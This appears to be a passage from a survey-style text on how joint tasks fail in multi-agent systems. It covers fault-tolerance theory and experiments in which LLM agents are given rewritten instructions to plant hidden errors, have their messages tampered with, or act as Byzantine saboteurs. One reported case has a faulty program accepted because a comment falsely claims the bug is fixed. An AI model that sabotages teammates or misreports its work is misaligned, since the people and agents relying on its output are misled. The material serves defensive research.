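In the queueing experiment, an alliance between two agents was unfair but arguably more efficient. Three agents, A, B and C, each needed a processor for a six-hour stage and then a four-hour stage, and only 20 hours were cheap. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. When promotion was free, A and C tended to promote each other, and both finished while B did not. Huang and colleagues treat this as a failure caused by monopoly, but no agent would have finished if all three had kept their places. Their first stages would have used 18 of the 20 cheap hours, and none could have afforded its second stage at the higher price. When promoting another agent cost $80, the alliance broke down early and only A finished both stages.

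Surplus was lost when agents failed to agree or left work undone. In a bargaining experiment, a supplier with costs of 70 faced a buyer willing to pay up to 150, so every completed deal created a surplus of 80. When the supplier knew the buyer's limit, it took as much as 68% of the surplus, but the deal still created the full 80. When it knew only that the buyer was in a hurry and had no other supplier, almost no negotiations ended in agreement, so the surplus was almost always lost.

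In a further experiment, three agents had five rounds to divide three steps of a project, and the project failed unless each agent took a different step. When all the steps paid reasonably well for the time they took, 4 of 12 runs failed. When one or two steps paid badly, 5 of 6 runs failed, because each agent waited for another to take them. Stating plainly that an unassigned step would make the project fail seemed to reduce failures when the steps were reasonably paid, from 3 of 6 runs to 1 of 6. These rates are very uncertain, with only three runs per condition, but the agents lost far more by waiting than they would have lost by taking the unattractive steps.

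## How each kind of deviation makes joint tasks fail

Suppose a submitter on the grid again splits a weather forecast into jobs that are useless without one another, this time fifty of them. A complete set of correct results is worth 250, or 5 per job. Computing them costs 100, or 2 per job, which leaves a surplus of 150. If one worker fabricates its result, it saves 2 but makes the forecast worthless. The other 49 workers have then spent 98 for nothing, so the grid loses 98 instead of gaining 150. Although 98% of the workers complied, one fabricated result lowered the surplus by 248, whereas fabricating the result of a stand-alone job would lower it by only 3.

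### Tasks that need every member, a majority or one

The harm from one deviation depends on how a task combines its members' work. *Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* (2024) describes the economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 distinction between weakest-link and best-shot tasks. The poorest performance determines the result of a weakest-link task, such as the forecast, while the best performance determines the result of a best-shot task, such as a search for a lost password. Other tasks succeed when enough members do their part, as when a group needs a majority of votes to act.

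The table shows how often a team of five succeeds if its members do their parts correctly and independently with the same probability.

| Each member's reliability | Task needs all five | Task needs any three | Task needs one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 7.8% | 68.3% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 1.0% | 31.7% | 92.2% |

Majority voting helps only if members are right more often than wrong. If each member is right 40% of the time, the team does worse than a single member would. A task that needs only one member to succeed tolerates the most deviation, but the team has to recognise the correct result. This is easy with a password, which anyone can try, but the team can't tell which of five weather forecasts is best until the next day.

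The structure of a task also affects whether members contribute at all. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks* (2021) finds that weakest-link games always have equilibria in which nobody contributes. If one member does nothing, the group achieves nothing, so the others have no reason to contribute. In a best-shot task, members can free ride on the one they expect to succeed, and the goal suffers only if that member fails. For tasks that need a minimum total contribution, *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) assumes that members get their contributions back if the total falls short. A refund makes contributing less risky, but the grid can refund only money, not computing time.

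### Fifty steps at 99% reliability

Now suppose that all fifty workers are honest and each errs in 1% of jobs, independently of the others. The probability that the whole forecast is correct is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

On average, 49.5 of the fifty results are correct, but about four in ten forecasts fail. The average surplus is 0.605 × 250 − 100, or about 51. Fifty stand-alone jobs with the same error rate would yield an average surplus of 147.5. For the forecast to succeed 99% of the time, each worker could make only about one error in 5,000 jobs. If each worker erred in 5% of jobs, only 8% of forecasts would succeed.

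If failed workers return nothing, the remedy takes little extra work. The submitter can give each missing job to a second worker, and if that worker also fails 1% of the time, 99.5% of forecasts succeed. Wrong results take more work to correct because the submitter has to find them first. It could have two workers compute every job and call in a third whenever the answers differ. If wrong answers never match, this makes the grid much more dependable, with 98.5% of forecasts succeeding, but slightly less efficient, with an average surplus of only about 44.

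Common causes of failure make this task more likely to succeed, although they make a vote less reliable. If the fifty workers always failed together, they would all fail on the same 1% of forecasts, and the other 99% would succeed.

### How coalitions fall apart

In an open system, a team can also lose members or fail to reach a decision. *Tackling Challenges of Robustness Measures for Autonomous Agent Collaboration*, by Jin, Kannengießer and colleagues, reviews research on coalitions, which are groups of agents that work together on a task. The reviewers searched six databases and judged 167 of the 1,956 results relevant. They stopped after analysing 43 of these because the last eight had added nothing new. Their list of 21 challenges and 24 solutions includes several ways a coalition can fail.

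Members may leave when the payoff is too small or their own goals are at risk. In the forecast, honest workers' errors alone could cause this. Suppose the submitter pays each worker 3, but only if the whole forecast succeeds. With a success rate of 60.5%, a worker expects to receive about 1.8 but spends 2, so it does better to stay away. The submitter would have to offer more than 3.3 to attract anyone who knew the odds. Leaving is not a deviation if the rules allow it at any time, but a worker that has promised to finish and leaves for a better offer is cheating. According to Jin and colleagues, one way to keep members is to reward actions that serve the common goal.

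Some members of a coalition may also form a hidden coalition, secretly working together against the others. One saboteur can spoil a task that needs everyone, so secret partners matter most in tasks that can tolerate a single bad member. The proposed defence requires agents to ask permission before they act. A mechanism then simulates the outcome and blocks any action that would make the whole coalition insecure. This protection works only as far as the simulation can predict the action's effects.

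Third, a decision can stall while it waits for an absent agent. If fifty members must all approve a plan and each is reachable 99% of the time, all fifty are reachable at once only 60% of the time. A member that has left for good will never reply, and the others may wait indefinitely. A member may be absent by accident, but it could also withhold its approval to obtain a larger share. Some agreement protocols avoid the problem by letting the remaining members decide.

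A coalition can fail even if nobody deviates. In an example from the review, one rule forbids an agent from communicating with strangers and another requires it to reach a goal with other agents. If all the available partners are strangers, the agent cannot obey both rules.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may be biased or incomplete, and they did not measure how much each solution helps. They call identifying malicious agents the most pressing challenge, partly because so much research addresses it. But the amount of research is weak evidence of how often malicious agents, rather than crashes or departing members, break up coalitions.

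### Choosing where the damage falls

Saboteurs can choose where to strike, as in the game about viruses, whereas independent accidents happen at random. Suppose a project has 25 essential steps with two workers on each, and a step fails only if both of its workers fail. If two of the fifty workers crash at random, the chance that they share a step is 1 in 49, or about 2%. Two saboteurs that can choose their jobs will pick the same step and stop the project every time.

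Random assignment removes much of this advantage, because the saboteurs then share a step in only 2% of projects. However, they can work honestly until they share a step, and then they will fail together. A crash, by contrast, can happen during one of the other projects, where it would do no harm.

A cheat that only wants to save money has no special interest in essential steps, and if its pay depends on the whole project, it has a reason not to cheat on them. This changes if it can profit from its step being essential. Once 49 of the forecast's 50 results are in, the submitter cannot get the forecast's value of 250 without the last worker's result. If no replacement is available, that worker could demand far more than the agreed 3.

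### One lost link

A joint outcome can also collapse when every agent is trying to do what its designer intended but one of them lacks information. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) studies agents that take turns choosing their best action, given what the others are doing. The most relevant games here are potential games, in which an agent that raises its own utility by changing its action raises the system's welfare, measured from 0 to 1, by the same amount. As long as all the agents can see one another's actions, every change an agent makes for its own gain also improves the system's welfare.

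Suppose agent 1 can no longer see what agent 2 is doing. It still knows the possible payoffs of each of its own actions, so it has to compare the actions by some summary of those payoffs, such as the highest, the lowest or the average. Brown and colleagues prove that for any nonzero influence of agent 2 on agent 1's payoff, however small, there is a game in which every reasonable summary leads the agents to an almost worthless outcome.

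In one version of their game, agent 2 can change agent 1's payoff by at most 0.06. Agent 1 starts with these payoffs:

| | Agent 2 plays X | Agent 2 plays Y | Agent 2 plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

Agent 2 is playing X, so agent 1 should play A. Without knowing agent 2's action, agent 1 sees that A yields 0.94, 0.97 or 1.00 and B yields 0.95, 0.98 or 1.01. B has the higher maximum, minimum and average, so agent 1 switches to B, and welfare falls from 1.00 to 0.98. Agent 2 still does best by playing X.

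A third agent, which can see everything, now finds an action that raises welfare to 0.99. This action also gives agent 1 a similar choice between B and another action, C. Agent 1 repeats its mistake, and welfare falls to 0.97 before the third agent brings it back to 0.98. Each cycle lowers welfare by 0.01. After agent 1 has made the mistake 93 times, welfare is 0.06 and no agent sees a way to improve its own payoff.

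So many small losses can accumulate only in a large game, and this one has over 26,000 combinations of actions. Brown and colleagues prove a limit for agents that usually choose their best action but occasionally try another. If a game has fewer than *k* combinations and agent 2 can change agent 1's payoff by at most *ε*, the agents keep at least

1 − 8*ε*(*k* − 1)

of the best welfare in the long run, provided that agent 1's summary lies between its lowest and highest possible payoffs. Three agents with two actions each have eight combinations, so with *ε* = 0.001 they keep at least 93.6%.

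Welfare also falls by at most *ε* when all the agents have the same utility function, agent 2's action is hidden from the others, and those agents rank their actions by the highest possible payoff. Less communication can thus give a better result, because no third agent keeps responding to agent 1's mistakes. Brown and colleagues warn against treating this as design advice without further study. In potential games with a single equilibrium, agent 1 could also avoid the trap by using estimates that follow the system's welfare, but it may not have the information to calculate them.

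The theorem shows that such games exist, but not how common they are. The agents also have no memory, and one that remembered its payoffs might notice that B had yielded less than A. But the proof does not depend on why the link failed, so an agent that hides its actions for gain can start the same decline as a broken cable.

### Faulty members in teams of language models

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how much one faulty member lowers a team's score. They used six existing systems of two to five agents, running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles with hidden traps, translation and judging which of two texts was better. In some runs, they rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made errors the others were unlikely to notice. In other runs, they intercepted one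 agent's messages and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The other agents were unaware of this.

| Team structure | Average fall in score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Linear: each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 |
| Flat: agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical: one agent oversees others that also talk to each other | 5.5 |

A linear team's work resembles a task that needs every member, because later agents build on whatever they receive. In the hierarchical teams, the overseer sees several versions of the same answer and may need only one of them to be good. But one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones did only programming, where faults did the most damage, so the mix of tasks may explain part of the gap. The paper's conclusion also gives falls of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams, which do not match the 5.5 in its results.

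A faulty agent lowered scores by 22.6 points in programming, 9.9 in arithmetic, 5.4 in judging texts and 4.7 in translation. One wrong line can break a program, whereas a translation with one clumsy phrase is still mostly right. Without faults, the teams beat a single agent by only about 5 points, so one faulty agent could easily make a team perform worse than a single agent.

Huang and colleagues also found that teams in two systems solved fewer programming problems when the faulty agent told others what to write than when it wrote code itself. The share solved fell from 29.3% with a faulty coder to 25.3% with a faulty instructor in one system, and from 26.8% to 22.0% in the other. This fits the idea that a saboteur does more damage if it can choose its role, but the differences amount to only seven or eight problems out of 164.

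Hidden errors did more harm than obvious ones. When the experimenters raised the share of wrong lines in a message from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems did better, because the other agents noticed and asked for corrections. Some teams scored higher than they had without faults, by as much as 12.1%. In one example, an agent asked its partner to correct a planted error, and the revision also removed a bug that was already there. But all six systems accepted a faulty program when it contained a comment claiming that the bug had been fixed.

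Huang and colleagues then tried two defences. They told every agent to challenge the work it received, and they added an inspector that checked and corrected all messages. In one linear team, rewritten instructions had lowered the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. The two defences together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

None of these faults is cheating for gain. An agent with rewritten instructions follows them and gains nothing, although its concealed errors resemble sabotage. When someone alters a message in transit, the sender has not deviated. The failures that Cemri and colleagues catalogued arose without anyone planting them. The experiments therefore measure what a team loses when it receives faulty work, not how a cheating agent would adapt to inspection.

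### Replacing a failed member

An inspector cannot correct a message that never arrives. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) tests a system that replaces failed agents as well as correcting their work. Each agent has a monitor that sends the agent's output to other agents' monitors, which check whether it meets the needs of their own agents' roles. For example, an architect's monitor checks whether a developer's program follows the design. If an agent keeps failing these reviews or does not answer in time, a separate manager replaces it with a new agent that has a revised role description.

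Lee and colleagues tested this on two sets of software tasks, a set of questions that require tools such as web search, and a set of graduate-level science questions. All the systems ran on GPT-4.1 mini. The experimenters shut down agents at random, scrambled their instructions or scrambled their outputs. In the hardest condition, each agent had a 20% chance of each fault. The table gives average accuracy over three trials, first without faults and then in that condition. The AgentVerse system recruits agents to suit the task but has no special defence against faults.

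| Task | AgentVerse | Challenges and inspector | MA-Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop software | 66.5% → 26.4% | 68.1% → 1.6% | 75.3% → 65.7% |
| Web software | 52.0% → 18.4% | 45.3% → 0.0% | 59.7% → 49.8% |
| Questions requiring tools | 24.3% → 7.7% | 30.1% → 3.7% | 32.7% → 24.4% |
| Science questions | 62.5% → 22.9% | 65.2% → 16.3% | 67.7% → 61.5% |

The defences that had recovered nearly all the loss in Huang and colleagues' test failed here. When shutting down was the only deviation and each agent had a 30% chance of it, accuracy on desktop software was 4.5% with those defences and 71.1% with MA-Mesh. MA-Mesh needed both of its mechanisms, review by other agents and replacement. On web software in the hardest condition, its accuracy fell from 49.8% to 17.6% without review and to 4.1% without replacement.

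Random shutdowns and scrambled text imitate accidents. If an accident leaves the agent's role intact, running the agent again works almost as well as replacing it. After random shutdowns, retrying reached 68.0% on desktop software and 46.0% on web software, compared with 71.1% and 54.0% for MA-Mesh. But when the experimenters planted an instruction that made an agent repeat itself until it ran out of time, retrying reached only 43.9% and 13.4%, because the agent received the same instruction again. MA-Mesh reached 66.7% and 57.5%.

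In another test, which came closer to malice, an attacker altered the outputs of randomly chosen agents to mislead the rest of the team. Accuracy was 52.1% on desktop software and 44.4% on web software, compared with 67.9% and 54.1% when outputs were randomly scrambled at the same 20% rate. The monitors also identified fewer of the affected agents. Deliberate damage was thus worse than random damage, even though the attacker could not choose which agents to target. The attack was still not cheating, because no agent gained from it.

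As in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the team's structure affected how much accuracy it lost to faults. Lee and colleagues made MA-Mesh use debates on the web tasks, where it normally worked mostly in sequence. In the hardest condition, accuracy then fell by about 11% of its fault-free level instead of 17%. But the debating team still completed fewer tasks, because its accuracy started at only 49.7% and fell to 44.5%, while the usual arrangement reached 49.8% even with the faults.

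Lee and colleagues assume that the monitors and the manager never fail, and in their experiments one operator controls every agent. In an open system, members would have to let strangers' monitors judge their work. A member could not replace someone else's agent by creating a new one, but it could give the role to another member with the right skills, if one were available and willing. A self-interested monitor might also reject a rival's good work to take over the rival's role.

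## Guaranteeing service when cheats and faulty agents are both present

The tests of MA-Mesh covered only the faults that its designers thought to plant. Because members of an open system may find other ways to deviate, *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) argues for protocols that provably meet their goals whatever strategies the members devise. Such a proof still needs assumptions about the members. Work on fault tolerance usually assumes that only a limited number deviate, while game theory usually assumes that all members pursue their own interests. In an open system, both assumptions can be false at the same time.

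### Why each classical model fails alone

Suppose the members of the grid keep a shared ledger of who has computed which job, with a copy on every machine. They have to agree on each entry, although some members may be Byzantine, meaning that they may deviate in any way and for any reason. A Byzantine member might report one entry to some members and a different entry to others. Protocols that let the remaining members agree anyway provide Byzantine fault tolerance. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, restate the classical result that *n* members, *B* of them Byzantine, can be sure of reaching agreement only if

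*n* ≥ 3*B* + 1.

The group needs more than an honest majority, because *B* members may never reply and the others can't wait for them. Each member therefore has to act once it has heard from *n* − *B* members. Any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*B* members, and this overlap is certain to include an honest member only if *n* − 2*B* is larger than *B*. With four members, one of them Byzantine, any two groups of three share at least two members, so at least one shared member is honest and won't confirm two different entries. With three members, two groups of two may share only the Byzantine one, which can confirm a different entry to each group.

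The bound covers deviations of any cause. Each worker in the grid saves 2 by fabricating a result, so without enforcement all of them might do so, and *B* would equal *n*. Aiyer and colleagues consider any limit on the number of deviating members untenable in systems where everyone may benefit from deviating.

Game theory works well when all agents are selfish, but a single faulty one can upset its predictions. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern, 2011), a review of attempts to combine the two fields, gives the example of a group of bargainers. If everyone stays to bargain, each gets 2. Anyone who goes home gets 1, and anyone who stays when somebody else has left gets 0. Staying is the best choice for each bargainer as long as the others stay, and no group can do better by leaving together. But if one of ten bargainers crashes, the nine who stay get 0.

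Like the forecast, the mere risk of accidents can drive selfish members away. A selfish member does better on average by going home once each of the other nine independently has more than about a 7.4% chance of failing.

### Altruistic, rational and Byzantine members

Aiyer and colleagues combine the two approaches in the Byzantine-Altruistic-Rational (BAR) model, which divides members into three classes:

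- *Altruistic* members follow the protocol exactly, even when deviating would pay.
- *Rational* members deviate if and only if this raises their net utility. The designer knows their utility function, which includes costs such as computing, bandwidth and fines.
- *Byzantine* members may deviate in any way. They may be broken, misconfigured or malicious, or they may be pursuing something that the designer's utility function leaves out.

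The boundary between rational and Byzantine members therefore differs from the one between cheating and unintended deviation. A worker that fabricates results to save 2 is rational, but one that does so because a rival of the submitter secretly pays it 10 is Byzantine. A worker with a defective chip is also Byzantine, although unlike the bribed worker it is not cheating. A designer who uses the model needs to know what most members want and to limit the number of exceptions, but does not need to find out why a particular member deviated.

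The model allows two grades of guarantee, and both cover safety and liveness. Safety means that nothing wrong happens, such as two honest members recording different entries, and liveness means that the system keeps making progress. A protocol is *incentive-compatible Byzantine fault tolerant* if it guarantees both properties and every rational member does best by following it exactly. It is *BAR tolerant* if it guarantees both properties whatever rational members do for their own benefit. The second grade is easier to meet because it lets members take shortcuts that break neither property.

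The protocol of Aiyer and colleagues tolerates up to (*n* − 2)/3 Byzantine members in a group of *n* and needs no altruistic ones. A group of eleven can therefore tolerate three Byzantine members, even if the other eight are all selfish. Classical fault tolerance needs only ten members to tolerate three deviating members, but those three include any who deviate selfishly.

The additional member prevents a conflict of interest. Members take turns proposing entries for a shared log. If a proposal is late, the other members want to finish the round so that their own turns come, but the proposer wants its entry accepted and might delay the round to achieve this. The protocol therefore excludes the proposer from the steps that complete the round, and the classical bound applies to the remaining members.

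### How the protocol makes compliance pay

Aiyer and colleagues used the model to build a backup service, BAR-B. Each member stores encrypted pieces of other members' files and receives an equal amount of space on their machines. A selfish member has an incentive to delete the pieces it holds, because this frees disk space and nobody notices until an owner wants a file back.

A member that accepts a piece signs a receipt containing the piece's hash, a short code that practically no other data would match. It must also sign its answer when the owner asks for the piece. If it returns the wrong data, anyone can see from the two signed messages that it broke its promise. Aiyer and colleagues call such evidence a *proof of misbehaviour*. When a member submits one to the shared log, all the others evict the culprit.

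Silence is harder to punish because it leaves no signed message. If one member accuses another of ignoring it, nobody else can tell whether the accusation is true. Each member therefore acts on its own and refuses to deal with a silent partner until the missing message arrives.

This refusal can do the silent member serious harm. In a group of eleven that allows for three Byzantine members, a proposal for the log needs replies from seven of the other ten. A rational member plans for the worst case, in which all three Byzantine members ignore it. If it has also failed to answer one honest member, it can count on only six replies and may never add another entry. The effort of sending the message is small compared with that risk.

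If a member doesn't answer an owner's request for a file, the owner can create evidence by putting the request in the log, where every member sees it. If the deadline passes without an answer, the members sign a statement confirming this. Four signatures are enough in a group of eleven, because at most three can come from Byzantine members. To avoid sending whole files through the log, the owner first records only a summary there and sends the request directly. The other member usually has reason to answer, because responding through the log would use more of its resources. For a 2-megabyte file, this shortcut reduced storage time by 40% and traffic by 80%.

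Some rules let a member send either of two messages, and only that member knows which is correct. For example, after a delay, a member must either pass on the proposal it received or report that none arrived. If the report were shorter than the proposal, a member could save bandwidth by lying. BAR-B therefore makes the report as long as the longest possible proposal, a technique Aiyer and colleagues call *cost balancing*. This removes the reward for lying but wastes bandwidth when the report is true.

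Late messages need a different remedy, because clocks and networks vary and a member can rarely prove that another was late on purpose. Each member judges the others' timing by its own clock and lists those that were late when its turn to propose comes. The listed members must then do *penance*, which means sending an extra message to everyone except the member that listed them, so that an honest complaint creates no extra work for that member.

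Penance outweighs what a member could expect to gain by being late. Byzantine members can complain about punctual ones, but the protocol limits how much extra work this causes. An honest member with a slow clock also has to do penance, so Aiyer and colleagues must assume that clocks agree well enough for membership to remain worthwhile.

The service gives more leeway to a member whose disk fails, because an honest failure would otherwise look exactly like a selfish deletion. The member can take on a spare identity, recover its own files and get a grace period for the pieces it has lost. To stop selfish members from faking disk failures, each member starts with only a few identities, for example three, and gets another every two years. The new identity also inherits the old one's unfinished obligations.

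### What the guarantee costs and assumes

The BAR-B prototype, running on eleven machines, stored 100 megabytes in 219 seconds and retrieved them in 90. The owner could recover the data even if three machines failed, because BAR-B encodes each file as ten pieces, any seven of which are enough to rebuild it. The pieces take up about 1.4 times the space of the original, whereas surviving three failures with complete copies would take four times the space.

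The log handled about 15 requests per second. Agreeing on an entry took less than 60 milliseconds with five members and 175 with twenty-three. An earlier protocol that provided only Byzantine fault tolerance needed 15 milliseconds on slower machines. Aiyer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to digital signatures, which BAR-B needs so that one member's evidence will convince another. They introduced no failures in most of their experiments, so these figures measure how much the protection slows the system, and the claim that it works rests on proofs.

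Those proofs assume that a trusted authority controls who may join and gives each member a unique identity. Aiyer and colleagues had in mind groups of 30 co-workers, 500 students in a dormitory or 50 non-profit organisations, and they exclude systems with open membership. In such a system, one party could join under many identities (a Sybil attack), so no bound on the share of Byzantine members would hold. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of networks in which agents with different owners find and hire one another, notes that such agents cannot be assumed to share an identity provider. BAR-B is open in Artikis and Pitt's sense, because no one controls how its members behave, but strangers can't join freely.

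The model also assumes that rational members don't collude. Aiyer and colleagues count colluding members as Byzantine, so the guarantee for a group of eleven no longer holds if four selfish members coordinate their deviations.

Failures with a common cause can also exceed the bound. If each of eleven members fails independently with probability 5%, more than three fail at once about 0.16% of the time, but this rises to 5% if one software bug makes all of them fail together 5% of the time.

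Finally, rational members must gain far more from membership than they give up. Otherwise they may leave, and the system may stop making progress. The entries already in the log would still be consistent, because safety does not depend on this assumption.

### Coalitions and (k,t)-robustness

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in an earlier paper also called *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, allow for both coalitions of rational members and members whose behaviour the designer cannot predict. They define three properties of a set of strategies, one for each member:

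- It is *k-resilient* if no member of any coalition of up to *k* members can gain when the coalition deviates together.
- It is *t-immune* if up to *t* members can deviate in any way without making any of the others worse off.
- It is *(k,t)-robust* if it is *t*-immune and no member of a coalition of up to *k* can gain by joining in a deviation, whatever up to *t* other members do at the same time.

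In symbols, let *τ* be the behaviour of the *t* unpredictable members and *φ* a joint deviation by the coalition. If *uᵢ*(*τ*) is the payoff to coalition member *i* when the coalition follows the protocol, and *uᵢ*(*φ*, *τ*) its payoff when the coalition deviates, then robustness requires

*uᵢ*(*τ*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*φ*, *τ*)

for every *i*, *φ* and *τ*.

A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient but may not be 2-resilient. In an example from the 2011 review, each player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets a payoff of 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. In all other cases, everyone gets nothing. When all choose 0, no player gains by switching alone, but any two gain by switching together.

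"Resilience" here means only that no coalition can gain by deviating, which is much narrower than dependability that persists when members or conditions change. The ten bargainers' arrangement is resilient in this sense, since no coalition can gain by leaving, but it is not even 1-immune, because it collapses if one of them crashes.

The 2006 definition is also stricter than the review's, under which a deviation counts only if every coalition member gains. The stricter definition covers a coalition in which one member benefits and forces the others to take part, for example by hijacking their machines.

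Abraham and colleagues then asked when members can do without a trusted mediator. A mediator in the grid could collect private bids and tell each worker which job to take. If obeying the mediator is a (*k*,*t*)-robust strategy and there are enough members, they can reproduce its effect by exchanging messages among themselves. The table shows how many members are needed for two mixtures of colluding and unpredictable members.

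| Condition | Further requirements | One rational deviator, three unpredictable | Coalition of three, one unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* > 3(*k* + *t*) | None | 13 | 13 |
| *n* > 3*t* + 2*k* | A credible punishment and known utilities | 12 | 10 |
| *n* > 2(*k* + *t*) | Cryptography and known utilities | 9 | 9 |
| *n* > 2*t* + *k* | Cryptography, a credible punishment and known utilities | 8 | 6 |

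A punishment is an action the other members can take, such as ending the exchange, that leaves deviators worse off than if they had complied. It lowers the number of members needed to cope with a coalition, but not the number needed to cope with unpredictable members, which may not care about being punished. With cryptography the guarantee is only approximate, and deviators can gain up to a small amount *ε*, because there is a small chance that someone breaks the encryption.

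These conditions are sufficient, and in 2006 Abraham and colleagues conjectured that they were also necessary. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2008) later proved tight limits and rigorously connected them to the limits on Byzantine agreement. If every member is rational, some tasks can tolerate larger coalitions. *Distributed Protocols for Leader Election* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018) gives a *k*-resilient method for choosing a leader in a fully connected network. The method works if *n* > 2*k*, or if *n* > *k* with cryptography, in which case even a coalition of all members but one has nothing to gain.

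In one of the 2006 protocols, a threat can work without anyone to enforce it. Suppose two rival firms each hold half of a secret, such as a market statistic computed from their combined data. Each wants to learn the secret but would prefer that the other did not. If they simply exchange halves, each does better by withholding its own.

The protocol hides the secret among rounds that contain nothing of value. In each round, the firms receive new halves, which contain the real secret with probability *α*. Neither firm can tell whether they do until it has seen both halves. If a firm withholds its half, the other stops for good. Suppose a firm gets 3 if both learn the secret, 12 if it alone does and 0 if neither does. Withholding yields 12*α* on average and complying yields 3, so a firm gains nothing on average by withholding if *α* is at most a quarter. At a quarter, the exchange takes four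 rounds on average. The more a firm would gain by learning the secret alone, the smaller *α* must be and the longer the exchange takes.

### Why a strategy without regrets is often out of reach

Robustness in this sense means that a rational member has no cause for regret, because it could not have done better by deviating, even if it later learns which members were faulty and what they did. Wong, Levy and colleagues (2011) find in *Regret Freedom Isn't Free* that many fault-tolerant systems cannot achieve this.

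The 2011 review by Abraham and colleagues gives a short proof that no useful protocol that requires communication can be (1,1)-robust if every message slightly lowers its sender's utility. In any such protocol, some member *i* must send the first message, to some member *j*. But *j* might be faulty and never communicate with anyone. In that case, *i* would gain by deviating from the protocol and not sending the message, because the outcome would be the same and *i* would avoid the loss of utility. The protocol therefore isn't (1,1)-robust. The proof holds for any number of members and any loss of utility, however small.

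The 2006 results avoid this problem because, in that model, a member's payoff depends only on who ends up with the right answer, not on how many messages it sends. In most real systems, sending messages uses resources. The proof shows that the definition is too strict, because it requires *i*'s choice to be best even with hindsight. It does not show that *i* would be wise to stay silent, since *i* doesn't know beforehand that *j* is faulty.

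Wong and colleagues propose *regret-braving* strategies instead, in which each rational member chooses the best response to the faults it expects. A member that thinks *j* has a 5% chance of being broken will give up 0.01 in utility to send a message that brings it 5 whenever *j* works, even though it will regret sending the message if *j* is broken.

BAR-B uses a cautious version of this idea. Its rational members judge each strategy by the worst that the Byzantine members could do, so they answer every message and guard against losing a seventh reply. Members that expected only average luck might take that risk. According to the 2011 review, if designers rely on a particular model of faults and the Byzantine members do something it leaves out, the strategy chosen by the rational members may be far from the best response.

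Designers can also tolerate a small gain from cheating. The review describes a system for streaming live video in which rational members can gain at most a tenth by deviating. Many owners would not bother to write or install new software for so little, especially if it might contain bugs. Allowing this small gain let the designers support members that come and go, which BAR-B does not, while keeping playback almost free of interruptions. Of the systems in the review, this one is closest to an open system, but its guarantee is weaker. An owner who deploys thousands of agents might find a gain of a tenth worthwhile.

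A designer might instead prepare for the most likely kinds of odd behaviour. In systems where members pay for services with virtual money, for example, some hoard the money and others work for nothing. Abraham and colleagues compare this to building a machine that tolerates crashes but not every conceivable fault. They also suggest making use of obedient members. Many BitTorrent users keep sharing files after downloading them because the program does so by default, although they gain nothing from it. If some members are willing to punish cheats even when they lose by it, cooperation can become the rational choice for the rest.

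None of these approaches ensures an efficient system. An equilibrium is stable but may be worthless to everyone. When sending messages uses resources, one equilibrium is for nobody to send any.

### Agreement among language-model agents

In the protocols above, a compliant member runs fixed code. An agent built on a language model may decide each time what to send, so it can deviate from a protocol it is trying to follow.

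*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports 600 simulations in which groups of honest agents had to agree on a number. Each of the 4, 8 or 16 agents started with a value between 0 and 50, and none had any reason to prefer one value to another. Within 50 rounds, they had to settle on one of the starting values and vote to stop. 41.6% of the groups succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Warning agents that there might be Byzantine members lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though every agent was honest.

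Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. Even one greatly reduced the chance of agreement. The groups mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on an invalid result, so liveness failed far more often than safety. In theory, agreement was possible with up to three Byzantine agents, since a group of eleven can tolerate three. These agents were also easier to withstand than those the theory allows for, because they had to send everyone the same message. But the experiments used only one attack strategy and two fairly small models from one family, so they don't show how well leading models would do.

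Anand and Pappas tested a classical remedy in a similar game with an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Fifteen honest agents had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, while Byzantine agents tried to prevent agreement by proposing very high or very low numbers. With six Byzantine agents, no group agreed, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

The remedy is a filter that discards the *B* highest and *B* lowest proposals before an agent chooses its next number. If at most *B* agents are Byzantine, every remaining number lies between the lowest and highest honest proposals. In the main experiment, the filter raised the rate of agreement to about 100%. Anand and Pappas also tested a filter that always discarded six numbers from each end, a setting that might be used when only an upper limit on the number of Byzantine agents is known.

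| Byzantine agents | Agreement without filter | Agreement with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from only ten runs, but the differences are large. The filter helped even when every agent was honest, probably because it left them with a narrower range of numbers to choose from. It helped much less in a network where each agent could hear only some of the others, because agents there often agreed without it.

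The filter also kept working when there were too many Byzantine agents for the theory to guarantee agreement. Anand and Pappas explain that their attackers always made extreme proposals, which the filter removes. Nobody had told the attackers about the filter, and an attacker that placed its proposals among the honest ones could get past it.

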